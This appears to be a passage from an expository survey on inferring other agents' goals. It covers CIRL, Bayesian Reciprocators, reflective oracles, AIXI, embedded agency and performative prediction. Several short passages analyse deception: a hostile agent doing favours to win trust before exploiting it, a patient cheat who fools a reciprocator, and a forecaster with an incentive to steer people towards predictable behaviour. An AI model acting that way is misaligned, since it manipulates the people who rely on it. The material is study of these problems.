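An observer who also plays the game can get more evidence by changing its own policy, which affects what the co-player's actions reveal. In the snack version of matching pennies, B gets a coke if A shows heads and B tails, and chips if A shows tails and B heads. Suppose A always tosses a fair coin, and B follows the exponential rule with β at 1. If a coke is worth 3 to B and chips 1, tails is worth 1.5 on average and heads 0.5, so B shows tails 73% of the time. If a coke is worth 12 and chips 10, the averages are 6 and 5, and B still shows tails 73% of the time. A could not tell these two cases apart however long it watched. But if A lowers its share of heads to one quarter, B shows tails half the time in the first case and about 1% of the time in the second.

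In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as when rangers choose patrol routes and poachers react. They prove that in some of these games, watching the follower's replies to one fixed policy never reveals enough for the leader to choose well, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy to get informative replies. The loss from acting on the inferred goal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. In the hardest games, no method can improve on that rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

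The follower in this model makes noisy choices, but it responds honestly to each policy. Poachers who knew that the rangers were learning from them might stay away from their favourite area for a while, so that the rangers would stop guarding it.

### When the other agent knows that someone is watching

Now suppose Ben is either friendly or hostile to Ann, with even odds. A friendly Ben does her small favours 80% of the time, and a hostile Ben does them 30% of the time if he doesn't think about what she will infer. After one favour, Ann's probability that he is friendly is again 0.73. But a hostile Ben who wants her trust can do favours as often as a friendly one. A favour is then equally likely under both goals, so her probability should stay at 0.5. If Ann doesn't realise this and keeps using 30% for a hostile Ben, five favours in a row will make her 99% sure that he is friendly.

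Ann can't solve the problem by assuming that a hostile Ben always copies a friendly one. If favours never won her trust, a hostile Ben would have no reason to do them. A favour would then be good evidence that Ben is friendly, and she should trust him. This is the same kind of regress as on Holmes's train journey, and randomising can again stop it. Suppose that trusting Ben gives Ann a payoff of 1 if he is friendly and −2 if he is hostile, so she needs a probability of at least 2/3 that he is friendly to trust him. A hostile Ben does favours only to win her trust, which raises his payoff by 4, and each favour lowers it by 1. In equilibrium, he does the favour 40% of the time. After a favour, the probability that Ben is friendly is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3, so Ann is indifferent between trusting him and not. She trusts him a quarter of the time, so a hostile Ben's expected gain from a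 favour equals the 1 he loses by doing it.

The 40% figure comes from Ann's payoffs, not Ben's. If misplaced trust harmed her more, a hostile Ben would have to do fewer favours for her to trust him at all. The probability of an action given a goal, which the inference starts from, is therefore no longer fixed, because it depends on what Ben expects Ann to conclude. She has to work out that probability and her conclusion together.

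A friendly agent may also change its usual behaviour to make its goal clearer. If Ben wants Ann to know early that he is going to the café, he can swing wide to the left well before the junction. The path is a little longer, but someone going to the library would take it only 5% as often as someone going to the café, so Ann's probability for the café rises from 50% to 95%. This works only if she understands what he is doing. If she thinks he always takes the shortest path, she may take the wide turn to mean that he is going somewhere else.

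### A goal that is unknown but shared

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally models cooperation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot does not. Both know the prior from which nature draws θ, as in Harsanyi's lottery. If the human wants coffee, the robot's goal is for the human to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

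In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human simply makes the two most valuable items. If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better, so the human makes two. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The total reward is 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that the two were about equally valuable and made 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human's own two items would have been worth 0.02 less, but the robot's would have been worth 4.1 more.

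The human should therefore make one of each when 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both below 51, which is when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects this will still respond the same way, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Acting as an expert who ignores the robot is not a best response, even against a robot that expects expert behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstration also visited other valuable areas. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. They did best when they expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns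 nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many goals that lead to the same path. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows how people ought to teach such a robot but doesn't test whether they teach that way.

Because the two players share a goal, finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with private information. A single planner can choose both policies in advance, and the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But at each step the planner must choose an action for the human under every possible goal. With three actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that avoids this exponential growth by exploiting the human's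 full information. The method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational.

The more serious objection is that the best pair of policies assumes the two players have coordinated perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a human to follow an agreed policy, and left open how two independent agents would arrive at matching ones. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a robot helping a person who chooses repeatedly between several options without yet knowing which is best. The person can use their choices purely as a code for what they have learned. If the robot knows the code, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but if it misreads the code, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

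Hadfield-Menell found that a robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely if its model leaves out something the person cares about. The framework also assumes that the robot and the person share a goal. A hostile agent could easily deceive a robot that assumes everyone is trying to teach it.

### Finding out who shares one's concerns

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied agents that have to work out whether others are on their side. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and to use them in prediction. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, cares about other players to the extent that it thinks they care about others in the same way. It maximises

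Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If it can pay 1 to give another player 3, it does so when this probability is above one third. It starts at one half with strangers, so it begins by cooperating.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who thinks Alice has a one-half chance of being one too, a one-quarter chance of being selfish, and a one-quarter chance of being altruistic. If Alice moves first and gives him nothing, Bob becomes more than 90% sure that she is selfish, since the other two types would refuse only by accident. But if Bob has just refused to give to her, a Bayesian Reciprocator would also refuse. Her refusal is then mainly evidence against altruism, and Bob's probability that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator rises to about two thirds.

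To make this distinction, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which could start an endless regress. Interactive POMDPs stop the regress at a fixed depth. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead assume that any two players have common knowledge of the events they both saw. Bob can then work out Alice's beliefs by inferring what an outsider who had seen only those events would think.

Bayesian Reciprocators first competed in populations of ten players that also included selfish and altruistic types. A program generated a new game for every interaction, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. From time to time, a player switched to the type of another player, usually a successful one, or occasionally to a random type. Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met for at least three rounds. With nine rounds, they still beat selfish players when almost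 30% of actions were accidental. They could also succeed when no pair met twice, if everyone could see a large enough share of the interactions.

The researchers then tested populations of 100 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, adding simple policies such as tit for tat. The simple cooperative policies failed when more than 10% of moves were accidental, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still won with two to three times as many accidents. Unlike tit for tat, a Bayesian Reciprocator that is confident in its partner can treat an isolated defection as a probable accident.

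The agents coped much worse with errors of perception. When everyone could see every interaction but misperceived it at least 7.5% of the time, selfish players won. Two players who have seen different things form different beliefs, yet each assumes the other saw the same events.

Cooperation does not always need this much reasoning. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports on simulations in which cooperative groups outcompeted selfish ones even though agents lacked advanced cognition and only adjusted their behaviour to each partner. However, an agent that infers what its partner values can apply that inference to games the two have never played.

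Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator without behaving like one, and that a cheat would give itself away after a few defections. But their selfish players consider only the payoff from the current game, so they never do a favour to win trust. A more patient player could give small gifts until a Reciprocator trusted it, then refuse a large one. The Reciprocator would recognise the cheat from that refusal, but would already have suffered the loss.

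The simulated players also start with an advantage, because the Bayesian Reciprocator's prior covers every type in the competition and so has a grain of truth by design. The researchers report that the results do not depend much on how much weight the prior gives to the Reciprocator's own type, but they leave getting agents to discover new types for themselves to future work. Bob cannot yet learn to recognise a player whose type is missing from his list.

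## Reflective oracles and agents that can model their equals, 2015 to 2025

The Bayesian Reciprocator had a list of every type of player it would meet, but an agent among strangers needs a much longer list. A list of every possible computer program would include any co-player that runs on a computer, but an agent that compares all these programs is not itself an ordinary program, so the list omits the agent and any co-player like it. In 2015, researchers mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California found a way to define agents that do appear on their own lists.

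### Why no program can predict every other program

No program can read every other program's code and always correctly predict whether it will show heads or tails. For any predictor P, someone can write a program D that runs P on D's own code and shows the opposite of what P predicts. (By a standard theorem, a program can obtain its own code.) P is therefore either wrong about D or never finishes. Logicians call this kind of argument *diagonalisation*. Nachbar's evil twin is another example.

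*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the argument to matching pennies between two programs that have unlimited computing time and know each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither ever moves. They couldn't predict each other perfectly by any other method either, because each would then show a definite side, and the loser would have foreseen this and switched.

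Extra computing power doesn't help players predict each other if both have it. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with one could predict any ordinary program but not, in general, a co-player that also has one. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same pattern for predictors that give probabilities. A stronger oracle makes the best predictor for the old set of hypotheses computable, but it also allows new hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger set is not computable, even with that oracle.

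Forecasting probabilities is not enough either. D could show tails whenever P gives heads a probability of at least 50%, and heads otherwise, so P's forecast would always be off by at least 50 percentage points. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that ordinary randomisation does not make exact universal prediction possible.

AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal learning agent, has this limitation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, building on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by considering every program that could have produced it. The prior probability of a program ℓ bits long is proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. AIXI applies this method to environments that respond to its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total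 reward.

No program can carry out these calculations exactly, partly because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. AIXI is therefore more powerful than any environment it considers. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game.

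### An oracle that may answer at random

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can also consult the same oracle. Each question names a program T, an input x and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p. The oracle must meet two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
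- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases the oracle may answer either way, or at random. If T always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the only such case is when the probability of a 1 is exactly p.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

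1. If a is less than one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. By the first condition, the oracle must then always answer yes, which would make a equal to 1.
2. If a is more than one half, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. By the second condition, the oracle must then always answer no, which would make a equal to 0.
3. So a must be exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and both conditions hold.

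If the program's query had used 0.3 instead of 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

This program cannot escape prediction the way D does, because the oracle gives it only a random answer, not the probability behind it. By querying the oracle with different values of p, a program can estimate another program's probability to any precision, but it cannot establish that the probability is exactly one half and then act on that.

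The two conditions must hold for every program at once, so it is not obvious that such an oracle exists. Any choice of answer probabilities determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers the conditions allow. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that some choice is consistent with the behaviour it produces. Their proof is closely related to the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

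The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but it can give either answer between these values. If it switches from yes to no at 0.4, it in effect splits the missing 20% evenly between the two outputs. Every program's output probabilities then sum to 1.

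### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. The answer is yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine. The program can refer to co-players who choose in the same way. The agent never has to run it, so there is no endless simulation.

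In matching pennies, suppose the co-player shows heads with probability 0.6. Heads is then better for the matcher, so the oracle must always tell the matcher to show heads. But the co-player wants to differ, so the oracle must always tell it to show tails, which contradicts the 0.6. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game played once, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium is produced by some oracle. The players' randomness comes from the oracle, and each player treats the others as an ordinary part of the environment.

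### Building the oracle by search

The existence proof does not provide a method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one such oracle is *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that converges to the right one, though it may never be possible to tell how close the current guess is. For example, one can guess that a program will run forever and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but while the program is running, nobody knows whether the guess is final.

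Their search first numbers all possible questions. At stage k, it covers only the first k questions and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. To test a set of answers, it runs each program in those questions for k steps, adds up the probabilities of the outputs so far, and checks the two conditions. If the answers pass, the search moves to stage k + 1, adds a question, and slightly refines the earlier answers. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different set.

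Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path through these choices never reaches a dead end. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search revisits it only finitely many times. Every answer therefore eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when.

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable, although a version within any chosen ε of the best possible reward is. A version of AIXI that uses a limit-computable reflective oracle is also limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strong and perhaps underappreciated argument for the reflective version, since it can model its equals and is also easier to approximate than AIXI.

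### A set of environments that includes its own best agents

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. They fixed one reflective oracle and took the set of all environments that a program with access to it can produce. This set includes every computable environment. A Bayesian agent gives each environment ν in the set a positive prior weight and predicts the next observation e, after history h and action a, with the mixture

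ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a),

where w(ν | h) is the current probability of ν.

The solution works for two reasons, the first of which is that the mixture belongs to the set. A program can approximate the sum from below by adding the contributions of more and more environments, but it may never be able to compute how much is still missing. The missing part is like the probability that a program runs forever, so the oracle can supply it.

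The second is that a program with access to the oracle can follow an optimal policy. Later rewards count for less, so by looking far enough ahead, the program can estimate the value of each action to any desired precision. But no estimate, however precise, can show that two actions are exactly equal in value, so the program compares them using the oracle, which answers at random if there is a tie. There is always an optimal policy that never randomises, but typically no program in the set can follow it.

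An environment that contains other Bayesian agents of this kind is therefore also in the set. Each agent assigns it positive probability, so each agent's prior contains a grain of truth even when the other agents are equally capable.

If agents know the environment and each other's policies, each can have a policy that is optimal against the others, and programs with access to the oracle can follow these policies. The policies form a Nash equilibrium and remain optimal even after an agent deviates from them. Agents that have to learn face a harder problem, because correct predictions do not guarantee that they will act well.

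### Accurate predictions and poor play

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Each round, both agents choose a side of the coin, α or β. The matcher wins if the sides match, and the other agent wins if they differ. Neither agent knows the rules or that it has a co-player. The matcher repeats α, α, β forever and the other agent always plays α, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the other agent wins the rest.

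The matcher could win every round by always playing α, and the other agent could win every round by repeating β, β, α. But each agent has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to environments where any departure from its current policy leads to zero reward forever.

Suppose the second agent gives this a probability of 90%. Departing from its policy is then worth at most 0.1 on average, even if it would otherwise win every round. Staying is worth about 0.33, so it stays. Since it never departs, it never sees evidence against this belief. Its predictions are accurate, and its prior gives the true environment positive probability, but it never reaches an equilibrium.

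An agent that knew the rules of matching pennies could not hold this belief, because it would know that tossing a coin wins half the rounds whatever the co-player does, which is better than one third. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that players know their own payoffs, so it does not cover agents that don't.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) introduces dogmatic priors and shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of programming language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The language determines which programs are short, and shorter programs get more weight. In Solomonoff induction, changing the language affects the error bounds only by a constant, but when an agent acts, its initial weights can determine which evidence it ever sees.

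### Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson described in 1933, avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true, rather than maximising expected reward over all of them. It keeps that hypothesis long enough for most of the discounted reward to arrive, then updates the probabilities and draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, half of the total weight falls in the next 7 steps and 99% in the next 44.

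The second agent in the example would draw a hypothesis without the disaster one time in ten. While it keeps to its old policy, hypotheses with and without the disaster predict the same observations, so this chance does not shrink. After 22 draws, there is a 90% chance that it has tried something else. When no disaster follows, it can rule out the hypotheses that predicted one.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero on average. Leike and colleagues conclude that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the set of environments, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 for any ε above zero. The agents don't need to know what game they are playing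 or that they have co-players.

But the agents may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes, because they cannot learn about parts of the environment they never encounter.

Experimenting can also do permanent damage. If one wrong move really did lead to zero reward forever, a Thompson sampler might make that move. It would still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from where it ended up. Leike therefore also assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes. Under this assumption, the average reward lost per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero.

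### Completing the proof

The 2016 paper also claimed that its solution immediately implies Kalai and Lehrer's original result for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, acknowledges that the earlier paper did not state or prove this fully correctly. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns beliefs about policies, but the 2016 paper had constructed a set of environments, not the required set of policies. It also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

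Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy ζ that serves as a prior over the set of all policies that a program with the oracle can follow, and ζ is itself in this set. For every policy π in the set, there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects each co-player to follow ζ therefore has a grain of truth whichever policies in the set the co-players actually follow.

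The best response to this belief is also in the set, so players who hold it meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time, although Bayesian theory never requires anyone to randomise.

As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players do not need to know one another's goals. Knowing a co-player's payoffs would not help, because players do not assume that their co-players choose optimally.

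Wyeth and colleagues prove again, in more detail, that Thompson sampling converges in unknown games. They require the prior weights to sum to one and to be computable to any precision with the oracle's help. Simplicity weights such as 2^(−ℓ) may not meet the first condition, and if they sum to less than one, an agent could fail to draw a hypothesis. They also extend the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, so that players can have different sets of actions.

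### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

The set of policies that Wyeth and colleagues use satisfies all of Nachbar's conditions except purity, which requires every randomised policy to have a deterministic version in the set. They give an example of a randomised policy that has none. In round t, this policy queries the oracle about the t-th program in a list of all programs and does the opposite of what the oracle reports as more likely. Every deterministic policy in the set appears somewhere in the list. If one is in position 1,000, it and the randomised policy are certain to make different moves in round 1,000, so it cannot be a deterministic version of that policy.

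The evil twin can also no longer reliably counter a player who randomises with the oracle. The twin can ask the same question, but the oracle draws a new random answer each time. If both answers are equally likely, the twin shows the opposite side only half the time.

Foster and Young's theorem depends on payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Because there are only countably many programs, programs with a given oracle can represent only countably many payoff values. With probability one, the drawn payoffs are not among them, so the players in the theorem are outside the set of such programs.

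Their argument also relies on exact indifference having probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle can influence the players' forecasts through how it fills in the probabilities of programs that never stop. This gives it enough freedom to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value.

Both impossibility theorems still hold under their own assumptions. For any particular payoffs, even ones drawn from a continuous range, some reflective oracle lets programs represent them. But someone would have to choose that oracle after the payoffs were drawn, and its answers could then depend on payoffs that the players are not supposed to know.

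### One oracle for everyone

The results about equals assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one the agents expect. For the two drivers at a junction, one reflective oracle has the first driver go and the second wait, and another has them do the reverse. If each driver consults the oracle that favours them, both go and they crash, because each expects the other to wait. That expectation would be correct if they shared an oracle.

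Learning may not fix this, because a policy that relies on one oracle may fall outside the set of policies that another oracle makes possible. The drivers could then lack a grain of truth about each other. Much as Harsanyi's players share a prior, these agents share an oracle, and the theory does not explain how strangers would come to share one.

Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical but find it hard to justify in general. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption matters less when the co-players are ordinary programs, which don't need an oracle because the set already includes every computable policy.

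Meulemans and colleagues obtain a grain of truth with a related device, which gives agents direct access to the predictions of a universal Bayesian predictor. Their agents also share the device.

### No deadline and no practical method

None of the convergence theorems puts a limit on how long the agents take to get close to equilibrium. Stronger guarantees exist for prediction alone.

In a 2015 talk on their reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor considered an environment that always outputs whichever bit the predictor rates less likely. An ordinary forecaster can be wrong every round there. The reflective predictor's forecasts converge to 50%, which is correct because the environment's output is then random.

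Kusum gives a bound on the total error, including for a predictor that understands only part of what it sees. For example, a co-player might always repeat one's last move in even-numbered rounds and follow no computable pattern in odd ones. Suppose that a rule gives a range for the probability of the next bit, and let dₜ be the distance between the forecast and that range in round t. The expected total of the squared distances satisfies

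2 E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the forecast can be expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,466 rounds. But the bound does not limit how late those rounds can come, and it does not cover how agents act on their forecasts.

The search for the oracle is also far too slow to use. At stage 10, each of ten questions has 1,025 possible answer probabilities, which makes about 10³⁰ combinations. Those ten questions cover almost none of the programs an agent might meet. Stopping early gives answers of unknown accuracy, and two agents that stop at different stages may get different answers.

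Leike and colleagues hope that limit computability will lead to practical methods. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stressed in their talk that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They argued that real agents will have to predict one another while uncertain about the results of unfinished calculations.

A shared oracle is easiest to justify when an agent predicts itself. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent can sensibly use the same oracle for its beliefs about its own actions and about its environment, since no second agent has to agree to use it.

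## Agents that predict their own actions as well, 2019 to 2025

Most of the agents described so far predict their environment and choose their own actions separately. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game, like the player to whom Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI, and never has to think about himself. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to change, and her own choice is one of the facts about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and it may contain copies of her.

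This causes trouble when Emmy knows herself well. The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that action, which is the probability of the action and the outcome together divided by the probability of the action. If Emmy is certain that she won't take the action, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Logical proof doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own code. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, the program takes the 5, because it finds a proof of "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

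1. If this sentence had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5.
2. The sentence would then be true. Its first half would be correct, and its second half would begin with something false, which makes an "if" statement true in standard logic.
3. The program can therefore prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence for which this holds does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the 5.

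The mistake persists because the program never takes the 10 and so never observes the result. An embedded agent therefore needs some way to consider actions it won't take.

### Environments that respond to a policy

Other agents may respond to how an agent generally behaves, and not only to what it has just done. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same way every day. Careful driving will probably look better, since it prevents accidents and adds only a little travel time. But once there are many such cars and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers will cut in front of them and journeys will take much longer. Comparing the car's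 careful and aggressive days therefore doesn't measure the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

Bell and colleagues model such settings as *Newcomblike decision processes*. These are Markov decision processes in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its action. The environment may respond to the policy in any way, so the model requires no assumptions about what the other agents want or whether they are rational.

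The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows your policy but not how your random choice will turn out. If you take only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p. Bell and colleagues set the value of a full opaque box at 10 and of the transparent one at 5. Taking one box is then worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5, so for any given policy, taking both is better. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 if you always take both boxes to 10 if you always take one.

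A policy is *ratifiable* if, given how the environment responds to it, no action would do better than the ones it takes. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one box isn't, because the opaque box would be full and taking both would add 5. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response changes continuously with the policy. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that Nash equilibria exist.

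Many ordinary reinforcement learning methods estimate each action's value and choose the highest-valued action more and more often. If such a learner settles on a policy in these settings, and keeps trying every action often enough for its estimates to become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which earns half as much as it could get.

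The same thing happens when a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs, as in Ann and Ben's repeated game, are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. If both copies cooperate with probability p and choose independently, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p. Defecting is worth more at every p, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 1. Yet the average payoff from the shared policy is 1 + 3p − p², which rises to 3 when both always cooperate. The learner misses this because it compares actions under its current policy, not different policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies, which do converge to the best policy they consider.

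A learner may also fail to settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find you. If he knows your policy, this is like playing matching pennies against someone who knows your probabilities. Choosing each city half the time is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy. An *ε-greedy* learner, which usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally experiments, never chooses at even odds, so it can't converge.

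A *softmax* learner chooses an action more often the higher it rates that action, following the same exponential rule as in models of noisy behaviour. In one variant of the problem, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and simulated softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges, because the rewards push it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

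A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10, against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner. In experiments by Bell and colleagues, ε-greedy learners kept switching between the three actions in longer and longer cycles. The researchers believe neither kind of learner converges in this game, but they haven't proved it.

### Forecasts that change their target

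A program that only makes forecasts can have the same problem if people act on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that when the bank forecasts a default rate of θ, the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ. If the bank starts with a forecast of zero, 10% of customers default. It raises its forecast to 10% and sees 15% default, then raises it to 15% and sees 17.5% default. The forecasts approach 20%, which is a fixed point because a forecast of 20% produces a default rate of 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*. It is the best forecast for the data it produces, much as a ratifiable policy's actions are the best given the response the policy produces.

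A stable forecast doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. If the bank counts a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and measures its error by the squared difference from its forecast, its average error is 0.1 + 0.3θ. This is 0.16 for the stable forecast, but 0.10 for a forecast of zero. The zero forecast is wrong, since 10% of customers still default, but it keeps interest low and makes customers easier to predict. A forecaster that minimises its error after people have responded can therefore have a reason to steer them towards predictable behaviour.

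Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining on new data leads to a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. They also show that stable and optimal forecasts are close together under these conditions. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. For example, if every 100 extra cars in a traffic forecast kept 150 drivers at home, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

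### Hypotheses about whole universes

In both of these theories, the environment responds to a policy or a forecast. An agent's choice can also be evidence about co-players who don't respond to it, if they make decisions similarly. Meulemans and colleagues designed their embedded agents to use this evidence.

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A universe therefore describes the agent's own policy as well as its environment, including any co-players. The agent gives each universe λ a prior weight w(λ) and makes predictions with the weighted average, ρ. This average has two parts:

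- The *self-model*, ρ(a | h), is the probability that the agent will take action a after history h.
- The *environment model*, ρ(e | h, a), is the probability that it will then observe e.

At each step, the agent uses the environment model to choose the action with the highest expected reward. It updates its beliefs on the action it has taken, and then updates them again on what it observes. AIXI and similar agents learn about their environment only from observations. Here the action counts as evidence too, according to the rule

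w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

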